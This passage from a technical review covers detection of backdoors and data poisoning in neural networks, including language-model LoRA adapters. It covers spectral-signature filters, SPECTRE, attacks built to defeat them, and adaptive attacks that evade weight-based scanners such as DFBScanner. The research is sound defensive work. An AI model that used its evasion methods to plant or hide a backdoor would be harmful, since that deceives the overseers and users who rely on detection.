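The poison adds a rank-one term of strength π(1 − π)‖g‖² to the covariance C, just as a trigger may add a rank-one term to an interaction matrix. If this strength is large compared with the ordinary variance, the top eigenvector of C points roughly along g, and the poisoned examples get high scores.

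Tran and colleagues prove that this works if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

‖g‖² ≥ 6σ²/π.

Under this condition, there is a threshold with less than a share π of the clean examples above it and less than a share π of the poisoned examples below it. The condition requires a gap of about 11σ for π = 5% and about 24.5σ for π = 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and smaller gaps often work in practice. The theorem doesn't cover the rule of thumb of removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples, since in the worst case nearly as many clean examples as poisoned ones could lie above the threshold.

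Suppose representations have two coordinates, each with variance 1 in both groups, and let π = 0.05 and g = (0, 11). The combined variance is 1 along the first axis and 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 121 = 6.75 along the second, so v points along the second axis. The overall average is 0.55 from the centre of the clean group and 10.45 from the centre of the poisoned group. A clean example scores 1 + 0.55² = 1.3 on average, and a poisoned one scores 1 + 10.45² = 110.

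Now suppose the first coordinate has variance 9 instead of 1 in both groups. The gap hasn't changed, but 9 is larger than 6.75, so v points along the first axis. Poisoned and clean examples look the same along that axis, so the scores contain no information about which examples are poisoned.

### Results on small colour photographs

Tran and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten classes. Their triggers were a single coloured pixel, an X or an L. They added 250 or 500 triggered images from one class to the images of another.

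With 250 poisoned images, the networks misclassified between 74% and 99.8% of triggered test images as the attacker wanted, and more than 90% in 12 of 18 attacks. After filtering and retraining, this misclassification rate in 17 of the 18 attacks was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the other attack, the difference was 1.5 points. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

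In the weakest attack, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but those were too few to plant the backdoor again, and the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

The filter relies on the poison's effect on the singular values of the centred representations. Adding poisoned cars to the cats raised the largest singular value by 85% and the second by only 16%. Adding poisoned planes to the birds raised them by 35% and 8%. The length of the average representation hardly changed in either case, so a defender who looked only at averages would have missed the poison.

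Applying the same method directly to the pixels failed. Ordinary photographs vary so much that one odd pixel has little effect on the covariance, whereas a trained network amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well. The method therefore depends on the network having learned the backdoor. The method also worked when a class was more varied. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it, the filter removed every poisoned image.

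### Amplifying a weak signature

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found much less favourable results for the same filter in *SPECTRE*. Using a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, they planted backdoors with different numbers of poisoned images and compared the attack success rate after each defence:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
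| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original filter made the attack stronger, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. The result with 250 poisoned images differs sharply from the results of Tran and colleagues, though they used a similar network and similar triggers, so the filter's success seems to depend on details of the set-up.

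Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to the problem in the second version of the example above. The gap between clean and poisoned representations often lies along a direction in which clean representations vary little, while the top singular vector follows a direction in which they vary a lot. SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction:

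h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂),

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean examples. In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 3. Its variance falls from 9 to 1, the variance along the gap stays at 6.75, and the top eigenvector points at the poison again.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so can't compute their covariance directly. Whitening with the covariance of all the examples would also shrink the variance along the gap, from 6.75 to 1, and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, a procedure designed to recover the covariance of the majority even when a small share of the points is corrupted. In the test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 124. With the ordinary covariance it removed 51, and without whitening it removed none.

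Robust estimation needs many examples, at least on the order of the square of the number of dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, but each label had only about 5,000 examples, so SPECTRE first keeps only the top k singular directions. If k is too small, the gap may be lost, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. No fixed k worked for every attack, so the algorithm tries many values and keeps the one that leaves the strongest signature after whitening. The same search over labels identified the attacker's target label in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

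The final score is another quadratic form:

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The matrix exponential, exp, keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^λ. If α = 0, Q is the identity and the score depends only on the length of h̃ᵢ. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top eigenvector. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the example, Σ̃ has eigenvalues 1 and 6.75, so Q has eigenvalues e⁰ = 1 and e⁴ = 54.6, and the direction of the gap gets 98% of the weight.

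The compromise helps because poison can show up in more than one direction. In one test with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE missed 118 when it used only the top eigenvector, three when it used only length, and none when it used the compromise with α = 4. In another test, where the trigger varied between the 250 poisoned images, it missed 97, 69 and 30 respectively.

### Which settings should a defender use?

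Both methods have settings the defender must choose without knowing the attack. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied how much these choices matter in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Their models write one-sentence summaries of Python functions, and the backdoor makes a model give the same reassuring sentence for any function that contains the trigger. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

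Earlier work on code adapted the filter to score examples by their projections onto the top ten singular vectors instead of only the first. Le and colleagues compared this default with 28 combinations of three settings: the number of singular vectors, the model that supplies the representations, and the share of the data to remove. The table lists the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, for the default and for the best combination.

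| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same piece of unused code each time | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Randomly generated unused code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Changes adapted to the surrounding code | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

Le and colleagues count the default as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although in one of the six both settings reduced the attack success rate to zero. The average improvement over the six was 42 percentage points. Even the best setting barely reduced the success rate of one attack.

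Finding these "best" settings required retraining the model for each combination and measuring how often the trigger still worked, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A defender would instead need a simple rule that predicts good settings, and the clearest pattern involves the number of singular vectors. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on average when the filter used one to three vectors, but only 11% with ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, in which a smaller π gives a weaker rank-one term that lies further down the ranking. With 5% and 10% poisoned, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences were small compared with their margins of error.

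A defender must estimate the poison fraction to apply the rule. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's score on a test set from the same suspect source with published results for that model. With 10% poison, the score on poisoned test data was almost 50% higher than the clean model's, because the fixed sentence is easy to predict. With 1% poison, it was at most 10% higher. The comparison can therefore reveal heavy poisoning, but a defender who finds no difference should still assume light poisoning and use many singular vectors.

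Researchers often compare filters by recall, the share of poisoned examples removed. Le and colleagues found that recall was a poor predictor of the attack success rate after retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.31 over all their experiments. The share of the remaining examples that are clean was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. Recall is misleading because it doesn't measure how many poisoned examples remain. Removing 90% of 1,000 poisoned examples leaves 100, which may be enough to plant the backdoor again, while removing 50% of 100 leaves 50. Computing either figure requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so both are more useful to researchers choosing settings than to a defender facing a new dataset.

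Other groups have changed what the filter measures or where it runs. *GradSentry* (2026) screens a language model's fine-tuning data before training begins. For each example, it computes the singular values of the gradient at the model's output layer, which determines how training on that example would change the layer's weights. It flags examples as suspicious if their gradients spread over unusually many directions. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train one model without sharing their data. Each participant computes spectral signatures on its own examples to select suspicious ones for further processing.

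### Poisoned examples need not stand apart

All these versions of the spectral-signature filter assume that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean examples detectably different representations. Tran and colleagues recognised this assumption as the weak point and wrote that an undetectable attack would have to rule out such signatures, or someone would have to argue that training never creates them.

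Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) constructed such attacks in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They start from two explanations of why networks usually represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones. A trigger has to override everything else in the image, so the network learns an excessively strong signal for it. Recognising a trigger also has little to do with recognising birds or cars, so the network learns it as a separate shortcut. A backdoor can work without either property. If the poisoned data make the network less likely to rely on the trigger alone, it combines the trigger with ordinary features of the image, and the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones. The attacker needs to control only a small part of the training data, not the training itself.

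They tested two attacks of this kind, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, on CIFAR-10. Each used 150 poisoned images with the attacker's label, as did the ordinary patch attack in the comparison.

| | Ordinary patch | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without a defence | 99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Poisoned images that spectral signatures removed | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Attack success rate after retraining | 1.3% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
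| Poisoned images that SPECTRE removed | 100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate after retraining | 0.8% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Removing images at random from the target class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker poisoned, would catch about 4% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE therefore did no better than chance, on average, against these attacks. It removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in all six ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, so the failure isn't due to a poor implementation.

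Another problem with the spectral-signature method is that it ranks examples by how suspicious they are but cannot show that a dataset is clean. On an unpoisoned dataset, it removed 15% of the images, and the retrained model's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

The attacks have limits too. Adap-Blend was less effective than the comparable ordinary attack, which succeeded 89% of the time, and hiding the poison better lowered its success rate further. The concealment also failed with around 1,000 poisoned images, when the trigger became too regular a feature of the data to hide. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues found a difference between the two groups when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best dividing plane. A defender without that knowledge has to find the plane among thousands of dimensions.

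So Qi and colleagues disproved the general assumption, but they say it is still an open question whether poison-only attacks can be perfectly invisible. Later work on defences accepts their main point. For example, *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) observes that strong recent attacks can easily break the separation, and looks for a different way to distinguish the examples.

### Two replies

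One response is to train the network so that poisoned examples stand apart again, as *LFPD* does (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024). Poisoned images contain the same trigger, so they share more small details than ordinary photographs do. LFPD finds ten corner-like points in each image, counts how many match between two images, and adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls the representations of unusually similar images together. It then uses a small set of trusted images to estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ of each class, and flags training examples whose representation h has a large squared length after whitening, (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). Using trusted images lets LFPD whiten the data without the robust estimator that SPECTRE needs.

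On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned, LFPD detected all the poisoned images in both of Qi and colleagues' attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of the clean ones. Training the model further to unlearn the flagged images cut the attack success rate from 84% to 5% for Adap-Blend and from 66% to 6% for Adap-Patch, and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points.

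These results slightly overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Guo and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise the difference between its true and false positive rates, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. They also used only one dataset. LFPD depends on the trigger having corners that match from image to image, so an attacker who knew this could look for a trigger without matching corners.

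*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) checks inputs while the model is in use instead of cleaning the training data. It follows each input through the layers of the network. Suppose a photograph of a car contains a trigger that makes the model answer "bird". In an early layer, its representation is probably surrounded by those of other cars, and the closest bird might only be its 40th nearest neighbour. By the last layer, its nearest neighbour is a bird. TED-LaST records the rank of the nearest bird at each layer, which might be 40, 25, 3, 1 for the triggered car and 4, 2, 1, 1 for a real bird. An attack can make triggered cars and real birds overlap in one layer, but the triggered car's representation still has to move from near other cars to near birds over the course of the network.

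TED, an earlier version of TED-LaST, used the same lists but compared each input with clean examples of all classes and weighted all layers equally. TED-LaST compares an input only with clean examples of the class the model predicts and gives more weight to layers that separate this class well from the others. It then uses principal component analysis to find unusual lists. It needs 200 clean examples per class.

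Mo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered) with recall:

| Attack and dataset | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 92.9% |
| Adap-Blend, traffic signs | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Adap-Patch, traffic signs | 60.1% | 98.0% |

TED-LaST's F1 score stayed above 85% on harder attacks designed for the same paper. However, half of the test inputs contained a trigger, and the detector allows false alarms on about 5% of clean inputs. If only one input in 1,000 contained a trigger, fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would contain one. A system that can send one input in 20 to a slower check could use such a detector, but others would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

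TED-LaST also addresses a different problem from Tran and colleagues' method. It can stop a triggered input, but it doesn't remove the backdoor from the model or identify the training examples that caused it. Of the two defenses, only LFPD restores the separation between poisoned and clean examples in the model's latent representations that Qi and colleagues' attacks removed, and it does so by changing how the model is trained.

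### Data and weights compared

The table sets these methods beside the weight-based ones from the earlier sections.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data, the trained model, a bound on the number of poisoned examples | Suspicious training examples | Weak signatures, attacks that suppress separation, backdoors written into the weights |
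| SPECTRE | The same | Suspicious training examples and the likely target label | Attacks that suppress separation, backdoors written into the weights |
| LFPD | Training data, control of training, some clean examples | Suspicious training examples and a repaired model | Triggers without matching local details, backdoors written into the weights |
| TED-LaST | The model, 200 clean examples per class, live inputs | Suspicious inputs | Backdoors whose trigger has not yet appeared in an input |
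| Eigenvectors of interaction matrices | The weights of a bilinear network, an output direction | Directions that may contain a trigger | Ordinary networks, triggers that share an eigenvector with normal features |
| Singular vectors of weight differences | The weights, a trusted reference model | Suspicious directions, sometimes words for the trigger or behaviour | Changes in matrices that the method does not examine |
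| Classifiers trained on weight spectra | The weights, many labelled models | A probability that the model has a backdoor | Attacks and training methods unlike those in the labelled collection |

For a defender, the most useful difference is that looking for spectral signatures produces a list of flagged images, which is easier to act on than the suspicious directions or probabilities (such as the TrojAI scores) that come from analysing weights. A person can look through the images, notice that many planes labelled "bird" have the same grey pixel, and so learn both the trigger and the target.

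Data-based filters work only if the backdoor came from the data that the defender holds. Mo and colleagues note that some attackers modify a model's parameters directly. Such an attack leaves no poisoned examples, so a filter would search a clean dataset, remove some harmless outliers and miss the backdoor. The same happens if a supplier trains on poisoned data and then hands over a cleaned copy of the data. Weight analysis examines the model itself, wherever the backdoor came from, although an attacker can try to hide from it too.

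A backdoor's trace in the covariance of the representations grows with the number of poisoned examples and with the squared gap between the two groups. The strength of its trace in the weights depends on how the network implements the backdoor, and the number of poisoned examples affects it only through training. An attack that defeats SPECTRE therefore doesn't necessarily defeat a weight-based test, or vice versa. Qi and colleagues' attacks make the network combine the trigger with ordinary features, which might also make an eigenvector harder to recognise, but we can't tell from their experiments, which were on representations.

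A defender who has the complete training data can also train a new network from random weights on the filtered data. This discards anything an attacker wrote into the old weights, without the defender having to detect it. Retraining is already the last step of the algorithm by Tran and colleagues, but for a large language model it may cost more than the defender can afford.

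## Can a planted trigger be told from an ordinary strong feature?

Most of the detectors so far look for something unusual, but ordinary features can be unusual too. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack.

Researchers pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained on these images were then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hat is a working trigger, but every altered photograph still shows a correctly labelled cat. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes networks trained on CIFAR-10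 more likely to answer "deer".

Every defence therefore depends on an assumption and can fail when an attack violates it. For example, many trigger-inversion methods assume that the trigger is small, so they can miss a larger one such as a hat.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They treat a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average output, on images with the feature, of networks whose training sets contained exactly k other images with it. (The output here is the margin by which a network prefers the image's label.) The feature's strength is

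s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such training image helps. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it hardly matters. The assumption is that no other feature shared by equally many images is as strong as the trigger.

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature follows fairly naturally from what an attacker wants. The trigger has little effect before poisoning and a large effect afterwards, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

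To apply the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of a poisoned CIFAR-10, usually half of it, and estimated how much each training image affects the output for every other. Images that share a strong feature help the network classify one another, so the researchers searched for groups with large mutual effects, removed the most suspicious images and retrained. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival defence, which assumes instead that poisoned examples don't help a network classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks and worse in the other two.

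It also failed at first on a dataset with 5% of its images poisoned. Each network trained on half the data, which contained about 1,250 triggered images. That was already enough for the attack to work well, so one more image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for picking out poisoned images was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when each network trained on 30% of the data.

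### From data to weights

The indistinguishability argument also applies to weights. Suppose one company photographs cats that happen to wear hats, and an attacker pastes hats onto another company's cat photos. If the two training sets are identical, the same training procedure will produce the same networks, and nobody can tell from the eigenvectors which company had an attacker. Likewise, the poisoned cloud in Seddik and Seddik's neuron example could just as well be a natural subgroup of the negative class, and least squares would produce the same curvature and eigenvector.

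In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) show that a detector with only the weights can't do better than the best detector with the training data, because anyone who has the data can train a network and apply any weight test to it. They also prove a limit on detectors that have both the training data and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

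Detection is hardly easier for real images, even though only finitely many are possible. Suppose clean images are drawn evenly from a huge set of possible images, and poisoned ones from a secret thousandth of that set. Each poisoned image is also a possible clean image, so the only clue is that poisoned images start to repeat sooner. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, a bound proved by Pichler and colleagues implies that a universal detector with an error rate of 10% would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images.

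The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it also covers poison that doesn't plant a working backdoor. No network would learn to recognise an arbitrary secret thousandth of all images. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific settings, and conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker or the data. Their result also covers only weights from standard training, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who edits weights directly, which may leave marks that training would not.

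A trusted reference model and a description of the fine-tuning can help distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary strong feature. If a supplier says it fine-tuned a model on mathematics, a direction that responds to one rare word and is absent from the reference model needs an explanation.

The strongest-feature assumption is harder to transfer to weights. The natural equivalent would be that the trigger has the largest eigenvalue or singular value, but in the experiments described earlier, some triggers ranked second, third or twelfth. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength by the effect of adding training examples, and they compare only features shared by equal numbers of examples. A defender can't work out that effect, or how many examples share a feature, from a single finished network.

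### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural features that act as triggers are common, so this problem matters in practice. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 such "natural backdoors" in 56 ordinary models from the internet, with at least one in every model. A patch covering less than 1% of the image made an ImageNet classifier give the same wrong answer for 94% of the validation images. Adding the word "tomatoes" reversed a film-review classifier's output on 90% of the test reviews.

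TrojAI calls these "natural trojans" or, since nobody intended them, "natural vulnerabilities". Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for them among the programme's false alarms by listing the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged. Across the first twelve rounds, they listed 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%), ranging from 1% to 14% by round. In one of the 14% rounds, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 listed models had trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. In some rounds, the listed models had also received more training against adversarial perturbations than other clean models.

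In TrojAI's second round, *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports natural backdoors in up to 40% of clean models, while the Johns Hopkins method lists only 2 of 72. *EX-RAY* counts every model in which a trigger-inversion scanner could find a convincing trigger, whereas the Johns Hopkins list includes only models that fooled half of the teams. When the scanner could search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted ones, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models.

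A false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a natural trigger, so TrojAI's researchers also tried to build some. For the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11, they optimised patches that imitated the planted polygons. Except where the search rediscovered a planted trigger, small patches on the sign worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and none succeeded more than 80% of the time. Planted triggers almost always reached 100%. This suggests the success rate could help separate natural triggers from planted ones, but the 94% patch found by Tao and colleagues shows that the gap is not universal.

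In another experiment, the researchers compared a satellite-image classifier's error rates under different conditions. Its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning (z-score −14.3). They count this as a natural vulnerability, though the difference may arise because pictures from that hour show different places.

TrojAI has no comparable count for large language models. Its study of the subject found little earlier work and examined planted triggers instead. A version of Gemma-2 with the trigger "thick" attended more to that word than did a clean version or one with a different trigger. The comparison used only five prompts per trigger, and a defender would need to know the trigger to repeat it.

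The two papers disagree about how much the distinction matters. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit both. Liu and colleagues think users can tolerate natural ones if they know about them, but should not use a model that somebody has tampered with. Both positions are reasonable, since the first is about whether the model is safe to expose to attackers and the second is about whether to trust its supplier.

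### What harmless fine-tuning leaves behind

Harmless fine-tuning also adds features, and subtracting a reference model does not remove them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tests two ways of flagging a weight difference, ΔW. One looks for a few dominant singular values. The other flags rows of ΔW whose length is more than three standard deviations above the average.

The spectral check flagged 34 of the 40 altered matrices in seven models, but three of these models did not produce the planted output when tested. Two of those three had row outliers of 92 and 105 standard deviations, larger than the outliers of 28 and 42 in two models whose backdoors worked. The size of the anomaly was therefore a poor guide to whether a model had a working backdoor.

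A control experiment on Llama-3.2-3B is more troubling for the detector:

| Change to the model | Matrices changed | Largest row outlier | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor written directly into the weights | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor from LoRA training on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless LoRA training | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The harmless model trained on half as many examples as the poisoned one, so the comparison may understate the anomalies that harmless training can cause. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so it shows that a flag can be false but not how often this happens.

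LoRA itself causes some of these anomalies. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of models before and after training on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, code and chat. LoRA training often created "intruder dimensions", which are singular vectors with large singular values that resemble none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never did. A strong new trigger would probably also create an intruder dimension, but finding one may only mean that the model was trained with LoRA.

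Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when an intruder will appear. The calculation resembles the one for a trigger in random noise, but uses the measured singular values of the original matrix instead of an idealised spectrum. This gives a threshold θ̄ for each matrix. If the adapter adds γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor, an intruder should appear once the adapter is stronger than its trained strength by a factor of

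s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

If s* is below 1, the adapter already has an intruder. In rank-256 adapters trained only on harmless data, the share of layers with intruders was 0% for OLMo-2, 8–17% for Qwen and Llama, 45% for Mamba and 91% for Mistral. A detector that treated every intruder as a backdoor would pass the OLMo-2 adapters but wrongly flag the Mistral ones. The formula separated layers with intruders from those without with an average AUC of 0.89, so a defender could use it to check whether an outlier is roughly what would be expected from an adapter of that strength.

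### One backdoor in a thousand models

If backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a repository of 100,000 models where 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, it would flag 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct. In a TrojAI test set, where about half the models have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

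An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.95/0.05 = 19, here from 1:999 to 19:999. A second alarm from a test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 27%, and a third to 87%, but only if the tests' errors are independent. Two weight statistics that both react to ordinary LoRA training don't have independent errors.

A single test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested only 50 clean models per base model. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers report no false-alarm rate.

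### From an outlier to evidence

One useful follow-up is to change the suspicious direction and see what happens. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of intruder dimensions and left the rest of the matrix alone. The models got much better at predicting the kind of text they had originally trained on, and lost very little on the new task. Reducing other singular values did not have this effect. The intruder dimensions were therefore causing the models to forget, which gives these outliers an ordinary explanation.

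The equivalent test in a bilinear layer is to delete one term λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² and compare the outputs. If accuracy on clean inputs falls, the model uses that direction for at least some ordinary inputs. If nothing changes, the direction may be useless or may respond only to a trigger. The overfitted edge pixels in clean MNIST classifiers would give much the same result as a trigger.

The next step is to find an input that activates the direction, add it to many clean inputs and check whether the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. This test rules out directions with no practical effect, but natural backdoors such as "tomatoes" would pass it.

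EX-RAY (Liu and colleagues) tries to separate ordinary strong features from planted triggers. It starts with a trigger that makes the model classify images of one class as another. At a layer near the end of the network, it finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between images of the two classes also swaps the model's answers. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the classes. It then finds the corresponding set for images of the first class with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. In one clean TrojAI model, two traffic signs were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. The "trigger" found by the scanner looked like that symbol, and the two sets of neurons overlapped substantially.

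EX-RAY removed 78–100% of one scanner's false positives but missed 0–30% more backdoors. Even after a large reduction in false positives, most alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. If a follow-up removed 90% of the false alarms in the repository example and lost no real backdoors, only 16% of the remaining alarms would be correct. EX-RAY also needs clean examples of every class, and it would mistake a planted trigger for a natural one if the attacker built the trigger from features of the target class.

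A defender could also train comparison models by fine-tuning the same base model several times for the supplier's stated purpose, then look for directions that appear only in the suspect model. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset, so models trained on similar data should often share them. Harmless outliers in LoRA adapters are also fairly repeatable. When Xie and Alanwar repeated training with different random seeds, a layer's threshold typically varied by only about 20%, and the layers kept nearly the same order.

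The comparison models need independent data as well as independent training runs. If they all learn from the same poisoned public dataset, they will all have the backdoor, and it will look like an ordinary feature. But if their data differ too much from the supplier's, a harmless feature of the supplier's data will look planted.

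## What can an attacker hide from a spectral test?

Most of the weight-based detectors described so far were tested against attackers who did not take them into account. Before releasing a backdoored model, a real attacker can run a published detector on it and keep changing the model until it passes. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

### When the attacker knows the detector

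Yu and colleagues ran such a test on DFBScanner, which compares classes by statistics of their final-layer weights, such as averages, lengths and biases. DFBScanner analyzes weights but is not a spectral test, because it computes no eigenvalues or singular values. Against ordinary attacks, it detected 97% of 4,320 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 4% of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. The researchers then trained 240 backdoored models for each of two adaptive attacks, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. One attack limited how differently the final layer could treat the target class, and the other left the final layer unchanged.

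| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored models caught | Change in clean accuracy | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 90% | – | – |
| Ordinary | GTSRB | 98% | – | – |
| Limited change to the final layer | CIFAR-10 | 65% | −1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Limited change to the final layer | GTSRB | 57% | −1.2 points | −2.2 points |
| No change to the final layer | CIFAR-10 | 12% | −2.7 points | −9.4 points |
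| No change to the final layer | GTSRB | 2.5% | −2.3 points | −7.9 points |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 12% of the backdoored models but also flagged 6% of the clean ones, so it did little better than flagging models at random. Hiding the backdoor lowered its success rate by nine points, but most backdoors in the benchmark had success rates above 90%, so one that lost nine points would usually still work most of the time.

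In this test, the attacker adapted but DFBScanner kept its settings for ordinary attacks. Yu and colleagues concede that a fully informed attacker can easily evade it, and suggest inspecting earlier layers as a response. The attacker could adapt to that too, though this would presumably be harder because more of the network would have to look normal.

DFBScanner caught all 44 models that Yu and colleagues backdoored with Adap-Patch, the attack whose poisoned examples SPECTRE could not find in the training data. It also caught all 40 models in which the attacker planted the backdoor by flipping individual bits of the stored weights.

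There is less evidence for spectral detectors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a classifier that made no mistakes on 300 new LoRA adapters, but they state that they assume an attacker who does not adapt to it. The classifier uses 20 numbers that anyone can compute from an adapter, so an attacker could check them during training. The published scores don't measure how well the classifier would do against such an attacker.

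Singular values alone may not be enough to reveal a backdoor. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) showed that an attacker can edit the last layer of a face-recognition network to cause errors on chosen people while preserving the distribution of that layer's singular values. A detector that uses only singular values, such as Z-PEFT, would then have little evidence of the edit. The singular vectors could still differ, but a defender would need some idea of what they should look like without a backdoor.

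### Does hiding always weaken the backdoor?

Yu and colleagues measured a loss in both accuracy and attack success when backdoors were made harder to detect, and the loss was larger for the attack that evaded detection better. For the face-recognition backdoor, however, Zehavi and colleagues argue from the geometry of the weights that the attacker should lose little by preserving the singular values.

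In a quadratic layer, the attacker can also reduce the backdoor's eigenvalue and compensate with a stronger trigger. An eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ contributes λ(vᵀx)² to the output. If the attacker reduces λ from 2 to 0.5 to stay below a detector's threshold, the same trigger has a quarter of its former effect, but doubling the trigger's strength restores it. The attack can then succeed as often as before, though the stronger trigger is easier to notice if people inspect the inputs.

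The size of an eigenvalue does not always limit a backdoor's effect, as Granziol's model of the input Hessian showed. So a trade-off is common but not universal, and for one special class of networks there is a proof that hiding a backdoor barely reduces accuracy.

### A direction that is present but invisible

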